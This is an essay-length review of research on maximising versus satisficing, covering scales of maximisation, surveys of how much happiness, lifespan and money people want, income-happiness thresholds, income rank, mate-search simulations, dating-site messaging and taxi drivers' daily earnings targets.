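Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, argued that the problem was the questionnaire. They defined maximising as a general tendency to pursue the best option, and thought that many of the 13 statements measured something else. One concerns fantasising about a different life, and another concerns finding it hard to write letters to friends. People who agree with these may well be unhappy, whether or not they want the best of everything.

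The new scale keeps three of the old statements and adds six, including "I don't like having to settle for 'good enough'." Students at an American university were given both scales and several others. The table shows the correlations for the 191 students with complete answers.

| | Maximization Scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | −0.24 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | 0.24 | 0.01 |
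| Indecisiveness | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Avoiding decisions | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Effort put into past choices, such as a car or a college | 0.08 | 0.21 |

On the new scale, nearly all the links with unhappiness disappeared, though a weaker link with regret remained. With 191 students, a correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true value from about −0.10 to 0.18, so a slight link with dissatisfaction is possible, but one as strong as the old scale showed is unlikely. The new scale also better predicted how much effort students said they had put into important choices, as a measure of maximising should.

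A much larger analysis in the same year helps explain the difference. Nenkov and colleagues, including Schwartz, scored the three parts of the original scale separately for more than 5,000 people. Cheek and Schwartz summarise the results in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (2016). People who had difficulty deciding reported more regret and depression and were less satisfied with life. People who searched more for alternatives also reported more regret and less satisfaction. Those with high standards reported more regret too, but they were no more depressed and no less happy or satisfied than others.

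So both sides were right about their own scales. The original score combines high standards with difficulty in deciding, and much of its link with unhappiness comes from the difficulty, which the new scale leaves out. Whether "maximisers are unhappy" then depends on whether struggling over decisions is part of maximising, which a correlation can't show.

### Wanting the best and searching for it

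By 2016, researchers had published 11 scales based on different definitions of maximising. Some defined it by high standards alone, while others left standards out and counted only searching and difficulty in deciding. Cheek and Schwartz proposed that maximisers have the goal of choosing the best option and the strategy of seeking out and comparing alternatives. They treated regret and difficulty in deciding as possible causes or effects of maximising, not as parts of it.

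They also distinguished wanting the best from having high standards. Suppose a cellist needs an instrument that can fill a concert hall, and only one cello in fifty is good enough. She tries dozens and buys the first one that will do. Her standards are very high, but she is satisficing, with a high aspiration level. A colleague with the same standards agrees that the cello would do but keeps looking in case there is a better one. Only the colleague is trying to maximise. Yet both might agree that they have the highest standards for themselves, a statement that appears even in the scale Cheek and Schwartz recommend for measuring the goal of getting the best.

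A person can also have the goal without the strategy. Someone who wants the best vacuum cleaner might spend five minutes buying whichever one a consumer magazine ranks first. Cheek and Schwartz would not call this person a maximiser, because he or she did not search, although a quick buyer may be just as unwilling to accept second best as a slow one.

Even people who all want the best are not necessarily in conflict. A factory can make the same top-rated vacuum cleaner for everyone who wants it, but only one cellist can own the best cello. None of these scales distinguishes between the two cases, so we can't infer from a high score whether a person's wants could be met alongside other people's.

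Low scores are hard to interpret as well. A person who disagrees with every statement may have clear aspiration levels and stop searching once an option meets them, as Simon described, or may hardly care what they get. Misuraca and colleagues therefore wrote separate statements for satisficing, such as stopping at the first alternative that works, and for "minimising", or putting up with whatever barely suffices. Cheek and Schwartz thought that some of the satisficing statements came closer to Simon's idea than earlier attempts had.

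### Do the scores predict choices?

Most of the evidence that maximisers behave differently comes from their own reports. When Schwartz and colleagues asked the Vancouver students to recall a recent purchase, those who scored higher remembered considering more products and taking longer to decide. Both links were weak, and people who think of themselves as careful shoppers may remember being more careful than they were.

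Coba, Zanker and colleagues (2018), in *Decision Making of Maximizers and Satisficers Based on Collaborative Explanations*, compared people's scores with their observed choices, although the choices were hypothetical. They gave 182 people a six-statement version of the scale and then 16 pairs of hotels. The researchers told them that the hotels in each pair were equally attractive in price, location and services. The hotels differed only in their guest ratings, for example in whether the average was 3.7 or 4.3 out of 5 and whether it came from 20 or 70 ratings.

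Everyone favoured hotels with higher averages and more ratings. The higher-scoring half cared less about the number of ratings. Having 70 ratings instead of 20 multiplied their odds of choosing a hotel by about 2.1, compared with 2.8 for the lower-scoring half. The average rating had a similar effect in both halves.

The pattern changed when Coba and colleagues scored the parts separately. People with high standards, who said they never settled for second best, gave more weight to the number of guests who had rated a hotel than people with low standards did (2.8 against 2.2). People who scored as maximisers on the whole questionnaire had given that number less weight, so the total score alone would be misleading about people with high standards. People who found decisions difficult relied more on the average rating.

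This supports scoring the parts separately, but the scale performed poorly in this study. Each part had only two statements, and answers to the two about searching were barely correlated. The study also couldn't test whether maximisers search more or refuse to settle, because both hotels were already on the screen and there were no others to find. How much to trust a high average rating from few guests is a matter of judgement, so neither half was clearly closer to choosing the best hotel.

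### Does maximising make people unhappy?

Schwartz and colleagues suspected that maximising makes people unhappy, but acknowledged that unhappiness might come first. An unhappy person is likely to be disappointed by many purchases, and may blame the purchases and try harder to find the best one next time.

The job study followed students over time, but it doesn't establish whether maximising came before feeling worse, because students with higher maximising scores already felt worse in November. When Iyengar and colleagues' statistical model included November's feelings, the number of planned applications and daydreams about other jobs, the maximising score added almost nothing to the prediction of how students felt in February. The maximisers may have been gloomier people to begin with, or the search may have already begun to wear them down, since the November questions were about the search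 itself.

Iyengar and colleagues thought it more likely that maximisers were less satisfied because they dwelt on options they didn't have. In their data, daydreaming about other jobs and wishing to have pursued more options accounted for much of the link between maximising and dissatisfaction. But this is weak evidence about causes, because wishing you had pursued more options is close to being dissatisfied.

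Experiments can test the direction of causation more cleanly. Cheek and Schwartz describe a series of studies in which Ma and Roese prompted people to compare options and aim for the best. This made them more prone to regret and dissatisfaction and more likely to return or exchange what they had chosen. So trying to maximise can lower people's satisfaction with a particular choice. But a brief prompt can't test whether years of maximising make people depressed.

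Cheek and Schwartz think the harm from maximising depends on whether people can find the best option. If one of three options is better in every way, a maximiser can take it and have nothing to regret. They predict that the unhappiest people will be those who want the best and search for it but can't find it. They also suggest that self-esteem may affect whether people want the best, rather than the other way round, because people with high self-esteem may feel that they deserve it. That would help explain why high standards don't go with unhappiness, even if fruitless searching causes it.

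The link between maximising and well-being may also vary between cultures. Cheek and Schwartz cite early studies that suggest this, including one comparing Japan with the United States, but they regarded the matter as unresolved. If those studies are right, the unhappiness in the American samples may come as much from how people there choose, and how many options they have, as from wanting the best.

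## Surveys of how much people want

Researchers can use surveys to study what people want without making them search for it. They ask people to imagine they could have any amount of something and to say how much they would choose.

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked people how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem and intelligence they would ideally want, and how long they would ideally live. They surveyed 2,392 members of the public in nine places, including the United States, Russia, China and Peru, and then 5,650 people in 27 countries.

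Most questions were like the one about health: "If you could choose your level of health, what level would you choose?" People answered that one on a scale from 0 (completely unhealthy) to 100 (completely healthy). Their ideals for themselves mostly averaged between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third chose 100 for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness.

On the happiness scale, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", which helps explain why people chose less. A woman who would want to grieve at her father's funeral, for example, has a reason not to choose 100. Her desire for happiness is limited by something else she values. Most people also chose less than 100 for health, though it is harder to see what is wrong with perfect health. They might turn it down if a doctor offered it, but I think it's more likely that many of them answered with what they could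 reasonably hope for rather than what they would like. If so, their other answers may also understate what they want.

The question about length of life had no upper limit. In the first survey, the median answer was 90 years when people assumed they would age normally and 120 when they imagined a pill that would keep them young. With the pill, 29 per cent wanted to live forever, so about seven in ten named an age at which they would be content to die. But a woman of forty who picks 120 is imagining a death eighty years away. To find out whether 120 years would be enough for her, we would have to ask her again at 119, when she would still be young.

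People also wrote down the IQ they would like. The average was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers at 228. Only about one person in fifteen scores that high, and not everyone could, because an IQ score compares a person with the rest of the population and test designers set the average at 100. The answers don't show whether people wanted to understand difficult things, which might in principle be possible for everyone, or to be cleverer than most people, which couldn't be.

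Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate ideals in places with a strong Buddhist, Confucian, Hindu, Jain or Taoist influence, because these traditions treat good and bad experiences as connected and always changing. They called such cultures "holistic".

| | Nine places: holistic | Nine places: other | 27 countries: holistic | 27 countries: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ideal for the self (0 to 100) | 74.4 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
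| Ideal IQ | 118 | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Median ideal lifespan, ageing normally | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Median ideal lifespan, staying young | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

The difference appeared in both surveys, but culture accounted for only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation in people's ideals for themselves. What people wanted for society did not differ reliably between cultures.

The gap might arise because people in some Asian countries avoid the ends of rating scales. Hornsey and colleagues answered that it also appeared for lifespan and IQ, where people wrote in their own numbers. They added that two Asian countries, mostly Muslim Indonesia and the mostly Christian Philippines, had some of the highest ideals. These are good reasons to think the cultural difference is real, but they don't show whether people everywhere avoid answering 100.

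### Money for an ideal life

Hornsey and colleagues also asked for an ideal income but discarded the answers, partly because some people seemed to have given a weekly or monthly figure. Two psychologists, Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno, later tried a different method with about 8,000 people in 33 countries. In *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, Bain (2022) explains that they asked people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and how much money they would want in it. People then chose one of several lotteries to enter. The smallest prize was $10,000, and each prize was ten times the one before, up to $100 billion, which would have made the winner the richest person in the world. The chance of winning was the same in every lottery, so nobody had a reason to choose a smaller prize for better odds.

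In every country, only a minority chose the top prize of $100 billion. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, puts the share at 39 per cent in Indonesia, the highest, 32 per cent in the United States, 11 per cent in Russia and 8 per cent in China, the lowest. Most people in most countries chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

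According to Reynolds, choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, few people chose $1 billion, and many more chose $100 billion. Those who chose $100 billion may have meant "as much as possible" and probably didn't have a specific sum in mind. Spending that much at $1 million a day would take about 274 years, and few people can picture how that life would differ from one with $1 billion.

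It is more surprising that so many people turned down a larger prize. People satisfied with $10 million could still take $100 million and give the rest away, so choosing the smaller prize suggests they think the extra money would make things worse. They might expect quarrels with relatives, disapprove of great fortunes, or want to look modest. Reynolds suggests finding out whether people's views on extreme wealth and inequality affected their choices. The prize was also hypothetical, which made the extra $90 million easier to turn down.

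Choosing the top prize also doesn't prove that someone is greedy. People who chose it were more likely to say they would use the money to help others or deal with social problems, though Reynolds reports that most would still have spent it on themselves. When they ranked their values, they placed helping others no higher than other people did.

The top prize was more popular among young people, and in countries where people put more weight on the group and accept more inequality. Sex, education and social class made no meaningful difference. But a country that is moderate about money isn't always moderate about other things. China had the lowest share of people choosing $100 billion, yet its average in the 27-country survey of ideals was higher than that of France, Germany or Sweden.

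These answers count against the claim that everyone wants as much money as they can get, but they don't show that everyone could have enough. If eight billion people had $10 million each, they would have $80,000 trillion in total, several hundred times what the world produces in a year. And $10 million buys a lot of other people's work today partly because those people have less money.

### Do wants grow with income?

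Some economists told Bain and Bongiorno that they had overlooked evidence from the economist Richard Easterlin. He used an American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car and a holiday home, they wanted and which they had. He concluded that people want about two more of these goods than they have, and that this gap stays the same as their incomes rise.

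In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain objects that Easterlin and his colleagues analysed selected parts of the data, such as one age group in one year, and sometimes used education instead of reported income. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) analysed all 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer of them on average.

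However, a list of ten goods can't record a want for an eleventh. A couple who own all ten will seem to have no unfulfilled wants, even if they want a yacht. Since richer people own more of the ten, their wants will appear to shrink whether or not they do. Bain accepts that the list is too short, but replies that Easterlin's conclusion rests on the same list, which seems fair. The new analysis undermines the evidence for a constant gap, but it doesn't show that rich Americans had enough.

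Broader questions in the same survey don't have this problem. Only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money, or a job that paid much more than average, and the share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Still, "a lot of money" may mean $100,000 to a cleaner and $10 million to a surgeon.

Bain writes as a partisan and says that economists defend the idea of insatiable wants for ideological reasons. He also reports that a journal editor who rejected the paper told him very few economists believe wants are literally insatiable. If the editor is right, many economists would already accept that some people have enough, and it is more useful to ask how many people do.

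Easterlin's *Income and Happiness* raises a different problem for all these surveys. It argues that people's material aspirations grow with their incomes over their lives, but that people expect their aspirations to stay the same. If so, someone who sincerely says that $10 million would be enough may be mistaken. To find out, we would have to ask them before they got the money and again several years later.

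### Does happiness stop rising with income?

Another approach is to look for an income above which people are no happier. Finding one would suggest, but not prove, that people above it have as much money as they want.

In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. They used more than 450,000 responses from Americans who had answered yes-or-no questions about the day before, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt sad. Eleven years later the psychologist Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000, in proportion to the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain. He had prompted 33,391 employed Americans through their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, to rate how they felt at that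 moment on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good".

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why they had disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalysed the phone data separately for the least happy people at each income, the happiest, and those in between. Among about the least happy 15 per cent, happiness rose with income up to $100,000, roughly the old threshold after inflation, and then barely rose. For those in between, it rose steadily across the whole income range. Among the happiest 30 per cent, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

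Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the yes-or-no questions had measured unhappiness. People with high incomes gave 89 per cent of the possible positive answers, so the questions could identify miserable people but couldn't distinguish contented people from delighted ones. The researchers suggest that the misery left at high incomes may come from causes such as bereavement and depression, which more money does little to relieve.

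All these differences are small. The correlation between income and happiness was 0.09. Median happiness was about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling of income. In the earlier survey, according to Killingsworth and colleagues, roughly quadrupling a person's income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

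The collaborators had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, an analysis with the same main title, used the same phone data but estimated the threshold from them. He fitted one straight line below each possible threshold and another above it, then chose the threshold where the two lines best fit the data. It fell between $175,000 and $250,000. Above it, happiness stayed flat as income rose, for both happy and unhappy people.

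This is weak evidence of satiation at around $200,000. Participants reported their incomes in 15 brackets, and only three of these, containing just over 9 per cent of participants, lie above Bennedsen's threshold. His method also assumes that there is one break and looks for the best place to put it. Bennedsen acknowledges these assumptions and says that the question needs more research.

Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, let the relationship between income and happiness take any smooth shape instead of assuming a break. Even among the unhappiest people, a curve didn't predict happiness clearly better than a straight line. Any flattening came after $200,000, where there were few people. Arslan also pointed out that the collaborators' two lines don't have to meet at $100,000. For the unhappiest 15 per cent, they imply a sudden jump in happiness at that income,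 which nobody had tried to explain.

Happiness rises with income over the range in which most Americans live, but the data above that range are inconclusive. *Subjective Well-Being and Income* (2013) compared rich and poor countries, as well as rich and poor people within a country, and found no income at which well-being stopped rising.

These studies do not show that people's desire for money is insatiable. They compare different people at different incomes, and happier people may earn more because they are happy. Happiness is also an imperfect guide to what people want, since someone may crave a promotion that will not make them happier, or become happier after a pay rise they never particularly wanted.

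### Having more, or having more than others

None of the questions so far asked people to compare themselves with others. Researchers can test whether people value rank by offering them a choice between having more and having more than others. *Standing in Others' Shoes*, a survey experiment, asked people which of two societies they would like an imaginary grandchild to live in. The societies differed only in how much the grandchild consumed and how this compared with others' consumption. Everyone else in both societies was a stranger.

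The researchers described the value of a society to the person choosing as

U = (1 − λ)Y + λ(Y − R)

The formula simplifies to U = Y − λR, where Y is the grandchild's consumption, R is other people's, and λ (lambda) is the weight on relative consumption. Suppose that in one society the grandchild has $40,000 a year and others have $30,000, and in another the grandchild has $50,000 and others have $60,000. U is 40,000 − 30,000λ in the poorer society and 50,000 − 60,000λ in the richer one, so a grandparent should choose the poorer society if λ is more than 1/3. A researcher can narrow down a person's λ by changing the amounts.

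This number measures how much people can gain together. If everyone's consumption rises by d, then Y and R both rise by d, and each person gains (1 − λ)d. If λ is 1/3, a rise of $6,000 for everyone is worth as much to each person as a rise of $4,000 for that person alone. If λ is 1, a rise for everyone is worth nothing to anyone, as Goetz described. If λ is between 0 and 1, people compete with each other but can still all be better off.

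The formula measures how far ahead someone is, so it leaves out some kinds of positional value. A man who wants the longest yacht in the harbour, for example, may be satisfied if his is longer by a centimetre. And a grandparent who chooses the poorer society may not care about status at all. A house near a good school will probably cost more where everyone else is richer, so a higher relative income may be the way to get an ordinary good.

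Someone who agrees with the Maximization Scale's statement "I never settle for second best" could want the best violin or want to be the best violinist. The graduates who compared themselves with other students during the job search may have wanted to beat them, but other students are also a good source of information about jobs. Giving the same people both the scale and the choice between societies would show whether those who score as maximisers also choose relative standing, which would help to separate these explanations.

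### Rank and satisfaction

Researchers can also study rank through surveys of life satisfaction, without asking people to make an imaginary choice. In *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being*, Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown (2026) used Gallup World Poll data from more than 90,000 people in 109 countries to compare the effect of income with that of income rank, a person's position among earners in the same country.

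Absolute income and income rank are almost impossible to separate within a single country, because people with higher incomes nearly always rank higher. Comparing countries helps separate them, since an income that is low in Switzerland may be high in Kenya. In a statistical model that included both, absolute income added almost nothing, while moving from the bottom to the top of a country's incomes was associated with an extra 0.97 points of life evaluation on a scale of 0 to 10, about twice the difference associated with a college degree.

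They also compared rank with relative deprivation, which depends on how much more other people earn. If a woman earns $20,000 and her two colleagues earn $30,000 and $40,000, a $10,000 raise for each colleague leaves her rank unchanged but increases her deprivation. In 80 per cent of countries, well-being was more strongly linked to rank than to either deprivation or absolute income.

The richest quarter of countries scored about two points higher on life evaluation than the poorest quarter. Rank alone can't explain this gap, because the average rank within a country is always in the middle, however much its economy grows. The statistical model controlled for national differences in health spending, unemployment and other conditions, and absolute income mattered again when the researchers removed these controls. I don't think the result with the controls supports Goetz as strongly as it first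 appears to, because good hospitals and plentiful jobs are among the things people gain when a country gets richer.

The result for rank was also somewhat fragile. When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues adjusted incomes for household size, rank was no longer significantly linked to well-being. They suggest that people compare the incomes they can see, without adjusting for how many children a neighbour has. That is plausible, but they proposed it to explain a result that didn't fit.

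*A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income* (Brady, Curran and Carpiano, 2023) used American data that followed the same people over time, which avoids some of the problems of comparing countries. It found that relative income predicted life satisfaction, distress and health much more strongly than absolute income did.

We can't conclude from either study that people value rank for its own sake. People near the top may enjoy more respect and more secure jobs. People may also judge whether they have enough by what is normal where they live. Their standard then depends on other people, but they may be content with a place in the middle. Life evaluation rose in roughly a straight line with rank, whereas it should have stopped rising past a certain point if everyone judged this way and had the same standard. But an average over people with different standards could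 also rise in a straight line, so this doesn't show that most people want to be first.

The link with rank was more than three times as strong in the most materialistic countries, and about 80 per cent weaker in those with the most civic engagement. Perhaps people who take part in local associations have other sources of respect, which would fit the commenters' suggestion that there are several status ladders. But countries with high civic engagement also differ in many other ways, so engagement itself may not explain the weaker link.

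### Whether the rich show what everyone wants

Goetz trusted the memoirs of the rich more than the wishes of people with less. He could say that a bus driver who asks for $1 million is only being realistic. If he is right, people should want more as they get richer and face fewer constraints.

The evidence on whether richer people want more is mixed. In both surveys by Hornsey and colleagues, people who thought their household income was above average had slightly higher ideals for themselves. In the lottery survey, socioeconomic status made no meaningful difference. In the American data, richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants, but perhaps only because the list of wants was short.

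These studies provide little evidence about the very rich. Ordinary surveys include few of them, and some researchers leave them out. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues, for example, excluded the top 5 per cent of incomes from their main analysis to stop extreme values from distorting it.

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 Americans across a wide range of incomes with two high-net-worth samples, of 49 and 2,129 people. The wealthy were substantially happier. Xataka On's *To No One's Surprise, a Recent Study Has Revealed That Money Does* notes that Killingsworth published the study himself, without peer review. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, he says that the continued rise in happiness with wealth counts against the worry that people aren't pursuing what makes them happy.

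The result doesn't show what wealthy people want. They have more comfort and a higher rank than others, and either could make them happier. They could also be happier and still want more. A better test of Goetz's claim would be to offer wealthy people the choice between societies and measure how much of their fortune they would give up to stay ahead of everyone else.

*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* describes a survey of communities, many of them Indigenous, whose members have very little money. Many of these people were very satisfied with their lives, and some communities scored about as high as the wealthiest countries. They were judging lives they had actually lived, whereas most people asked about $100 billion can only imagine having it. So their answers count as evidence even if, as Goetz could say, they have never had the chance to find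 out what they want.

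## Field records of partners, jobs and earnings

The LessWrong commenter who called people "maximizer-satisficers" gave the example of mates, saying that people look for the best one they think they can get. Choosing a partner matters far more than choosing a snack, and it also differs from shopping because the other person has to agree to the marriage.

### Standards for a partner

*From Pride and Prejudice to Persuasion* (Todd and Miller, 1999) used computer simulations to look for simple rules that would work for someone in this position. It began with an easier problem in which only one side chooses. A hundred candidates appear one at a time in random order, and the searcher must accept or reject each before seeing the next. To have the best chance of getting the very best candidate, the searcher should pass over the first 37 and then accept the next one who is better than all of them.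 This rule finds the best candidate only 37 per cent of the time, and the searcher looks at 74 candidates on average.

A searcher who would be happy with a very good partner can stop much sooner than one who wants the best. Letting only 10 candidates pass makes the partner's average quality about as high as it can be, and the search ends after about 34 candidates. Even with 1,000 candidates, the searcher needs to let only 10 to 30 pass. Todd and Miller therefore proposed a rule called "Try a Dozen", in which the searcher uses the best of the first twelve people as an aspiration level and accepts the next person who exceeds it.

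Try a Dozen fails when everybody uses it. In a second simulation, 100 men and 100 women each had a "mate value" between 0 and 100, visible to everyone of the opposite sex. They met some members of the opposite sex to set their aspiration levels, then met others at random and paired off if both proposed. Only about eight couples formed. The best of twelve people drawn at random from this scale scores about 92 on average. Only about eight men and eight women score higher, so most of the others were proposing only to people who would turn them down.

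All 200 used a satisficing search, and nearly all ended up alone. Todd and Miller then tried other ways of setting the aspiration level.

| How people set their aspiration level | Couples, out of a possible 100 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first person they met | About 50 | Partners differed by nearly 25 points on average |
| Best of the first twelve | About 8 | Only people with very high values paired off |
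| Five points below their own value | Most | Partners were well matched |
| Up after every offer, down after every refusal | About 40 | Mostly people with low values paired off |
| Up after offers from people above them, down after refusals from people below them, by a fixed amount | About 40 | Mostly people with high values paired off |
| The same, but by half the difference in value | About 50 | Partners were fairly well matched |

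The third rule did best, but people have to know their own value to use it. The last rule lets them learn that value from how others respond to them. A person who starts with an aspiration level of 50 and gets an offer from someone whose value is 80 raises that level to 65. Meeting about 20 people was enough to get most of the benefit.

These rules fit Simon's idea that aspiration levels rise and fall with experience, but they don't make people want less. In the simulation, a man worth 30 who pairs with a woman worth 30 has accepted what he can get, but he would still prefer a woman worth 80. Economists call a set of couples stable if no two people would both prefer each other to their current partners. If everyone agrees on who is desirable, the only stable arrangement pairs the top man with the top woman, the second with the second, and so on. No one can then get a better partner, although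 99 of the 100 men would prefer another man's partner.

How much of this carries over to real life depends on whether people agree about who is desirable, which a simulation can't tell us.

### Messages that nobody answered

Married couples tend to resemble each other in age, education and looks, perhaps because people prefer partners like themselves. But couples would also resemble each other if everyone wanted the most desirable partner, because the most desirable people would pair off with each other, then the next most desirable, and so on. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know whom people approached without success.

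Bruch and Newman (2018), in *Aspirational pursuit of mates in online dating markets*, had this information for heterosexual users of a popular American dating site in New York, Boston, Chicago and Seattle. They analysed who wrote to whom during January 2014. To measure how desirable each user was, they used PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages:

x_i = 1 + 0.85 × Σ (x_j / n_j)

Here x_i is a user's score, the sum covers everyone who wrote or replied to that user, and n_j is the number of people whom user j wrote or replied to. A message from someone with a score of 10 adds 1.7 points if that person wrote to five people and 0.17 if they wrote to fifty. A user therefore scores highly by attracting people who are in demand and write to few others. Bruch and Newman then ranked the men and women in each city separately.

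Users most often wrote to people of about their own rank. But many wrote to people ranked higher and hardly anyone wrote to people ranked much lower, so on average men wrote to women 26 per cent further up the rankings than themselves, and women wrote to men 23 per cent further up. Men were more than twice as likely to get a reply from women ranked below them as from women ranked above them, whose reply rate never exceeded 21 per cent.

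Part of the upward tilt comes from how rank is measured. The most popular user, a 30-year-old woman in New York, received 1,504 messages in the month. Those messages helped to give her a high rank, so most of the men who wrote to her will appear to have aimed high. Bruch and Newman acknowledge this in a note, but say the measure doesn't determine the other details, such as the peak at people's own rank and the similarity between cities. That seems right, but we still shouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, which is about 25 per cent.

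An earlier study by Taylor and colleagues found that popular people tended to write to popular people, and took this to mean that people pursue their equals. Bruch and Newman point out that the correlation can't show this, because it would be equally strong whether everyone wrote to someone of their own rank or to someone 20 places above them.

Bruch told Scientific American that people are "optimistic realists". This looks more like maximising while allowing for the chance of rejection than like satisficing. A man who would be content with a woman of his own rank has little reason to write to one who is less likely to answer. But the users who aimed highest sent the fewest messages, although we might expect people with a low chance of a reply to send more. They wrote longer messages instead, which made little difference to their chances. Because a message commits nobody to anything, these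 records of whom people hoped for don't show whom they would have settled for.

Unlike the laboratory tasks, the dating records include real rivals. At most one of the men who wrote to the woman in New York could marry her. Rivalry is less severe than a single national ranking would suggest, because people don't all compete for the same partners. In a later analysis of several million users, Bruch and Newman (2019) found that each city's dating market divides into smaller ones by age and ethnicity, and that the ratio of men to women varies widely between these markets, with more men in the younger ones. If 120 men and 100 women each want one partner of the opposite sex, 20 men will go without, even if everyone would accept anyone.

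### Enough of some things

A person can have a minimum standard for some traits while wanting as much as possible of others. Li, Bailey and colleagues (2002) tested this with hypothetical choices in *The Necessities and Luxuries of Mate Preferences*. They asked 71 adults at a Chicago airport to design an ideal spouse by spending 20, 40 or 60 "mate dollars" on ten traits. Each dollar raised one trait by ten percentile points, so eight dollars on intelligence bought a spouse at the 80th percentile. They then gave 178 students a similar task with five traits.

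Economists call something a necessity if people spend a smaller share of their money on it as they get richer, and a luxury if they spend a larger share. The table compares how people spent their first 20 dollars with how they spent the last 20 dollars of the largest budget.

| | Share of first 20 dollars | Share of last 20 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Physical attractiveness (men at the airport) | 21% | 7% |
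| Yearly income (women at the airport) | 17% | 7% |
| Physical attractiveness (male students) | 31% | 24% |
| Social level (female students) | 27% | 22% |
| Creativity (male students) | 10% | 19% |
| Creativity (female students) | 8% | 17% |

Men treated looks as a necessity in both experiments. At the airport, women treated income as a necessity, and both sexes treated intelligence as one. The fall for social level among female students was too small to pass the researchers' strictest statistical test. Creativity was a luxury for everyone. *Mate Preference Necessities in Long- and Short-Term Mating* (Li, 2007) later replicated the findings for small budgets.

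Li and colleagues call the desire for necessities satiable, but they don't mean that having more eventually adds nothing. Male students with plenty to spend still put about a quarter of their last 20 dollars into looks, more than into any other trait. Their spending on looks may have fallen partly because the researchers made each further step in a trait more expensive than the last, to stop anyone from reaching the maximum. A man who had already bought a lot of beauty could therefore get more for his money from other traits, even if he wanted beauty as much as before.

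A third experiment avoided this problem. Li and colleagues gave 58 students 30 invented candidates for marriage and let them uncover whether each was in the bottom, middle or top third for five traits. Men most often checked looks first, and women most often checked social level first, with kindness a close second. For looks and social level, moving a candidate from the bottom third to the middle raised the chance of acceptance more than moving one from the middle to the top. Kindness also helped, but its benefit did not level off.

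This is fairly good evidence that people have something like an aspiration level for particular traits, at least when they imagine a spouse. It also suggests less conflict than there would be if every man insisted on the most beautiful woman. Some conflict remains because the experiments defined traits by rank. If everyone requires a spouse outside the bottom third for looks, a third of people will not meet that requirement, however attractive the population becomes.

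People who seek "the best mate they think they can get" are maximising under constraint, though they may settle for good enough income or looks. None of these studies observed what people did when a better partner became available.

### Taxi drivers and the daily target

New York taxi drivers have given economists a clearer test, because they choose their own hours and their earnings are on record. Suppose a driver goes home each day once he has made $200. On a good day, at $25 an hour, he stops after eight hours. On a bad day, at $20 an hour, he needs ten. Over the two days he makes $400 in 18 hours. If he worked ten hours on the good day and eight on the bad one, he would make $410 in the same time. So drivers who stop at a target should work fewer hours when the hourly wage is higher, whereas drivers who are trying to get the most out of their time should usually work more.

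Camerer, Babcock and colleagues (1997), in *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers*, used three samples of drivers' records to test whether drivers work towards a daily earnings target. Taxis suited the test because a driver's hourly wage was similar throughout a day but unrelated to the next day's. In two of the three samples, drivers worked significantly fewer hours when the wage was higher. Inexperienced drivers, on average, reduced their hours by about enough to leave the day's earnings unchanged, as an exact target would predict.

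More experienced drivers behaved less like this. They may have learned that targets cost them money, or drivers who kept to targets may have been more likely to leave the trade.

Errors in recorded hours can make drivers appear to be working toward an earnings target. If researchers calculate the hourly wage by dividing a day's earnings by the hours recorded, a log that shows ten hours for an eight-hour shift will make the day look both longer and worse paid. Researchers can guard against this by using what other drivers earned per hour on the same day instead.

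The economist Henry Farber proposed looking within each shift instead. His *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* argues that one day's earnings are too small a part of a driver's income to affect how much he wants to work, unless he cares very little about the future or can't spread his money between days. A driver without a target should therefore stop because of the hours he has worked, not the money he has made. For example, two drivers have each been out for eight hours, and one has made $150 and the other $220. If both have a target of $200, only the second should have gone home. If neither has a target and business is equally good for both, they should be about equally likely to stop.

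Farber (2014) returned to the original question in *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, using records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013. This time, drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have anticipated the higher earnings. This fits the standard economic model and not the target model.

The title refers to a popular explanation for the shortage of taxis in wet weather, that drivers reach their earnings targets early and go home. According to a summary on the website Decision Science News, Farber found that more people want taxis when it rains and fewer drivers are working, but drivers earn no more per hour than usual, so they can't be reaching their targets sooner. Farber concluded that fewer of them work because driving in the rain is less pleasant.

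Farber's evidence covers far more trips and is the better guide to what drivers typically do, but it doesn't rule out that some drivers have a target. Drivers can work longer on good days on average even if some, perhaps the newest, go home early.

Neither result shows whether drivers want unlimited money. The driver who stops at $200 will be back tomorrow for another $200, so his daily target doesn't show how much money would be enough for him. The driver who works longer when business is good still goes home eventually, because he also wants to sleep and see his family. If he is maximising anything, it is some balance between money and everything else.

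### Firms that look for something better when profits fall

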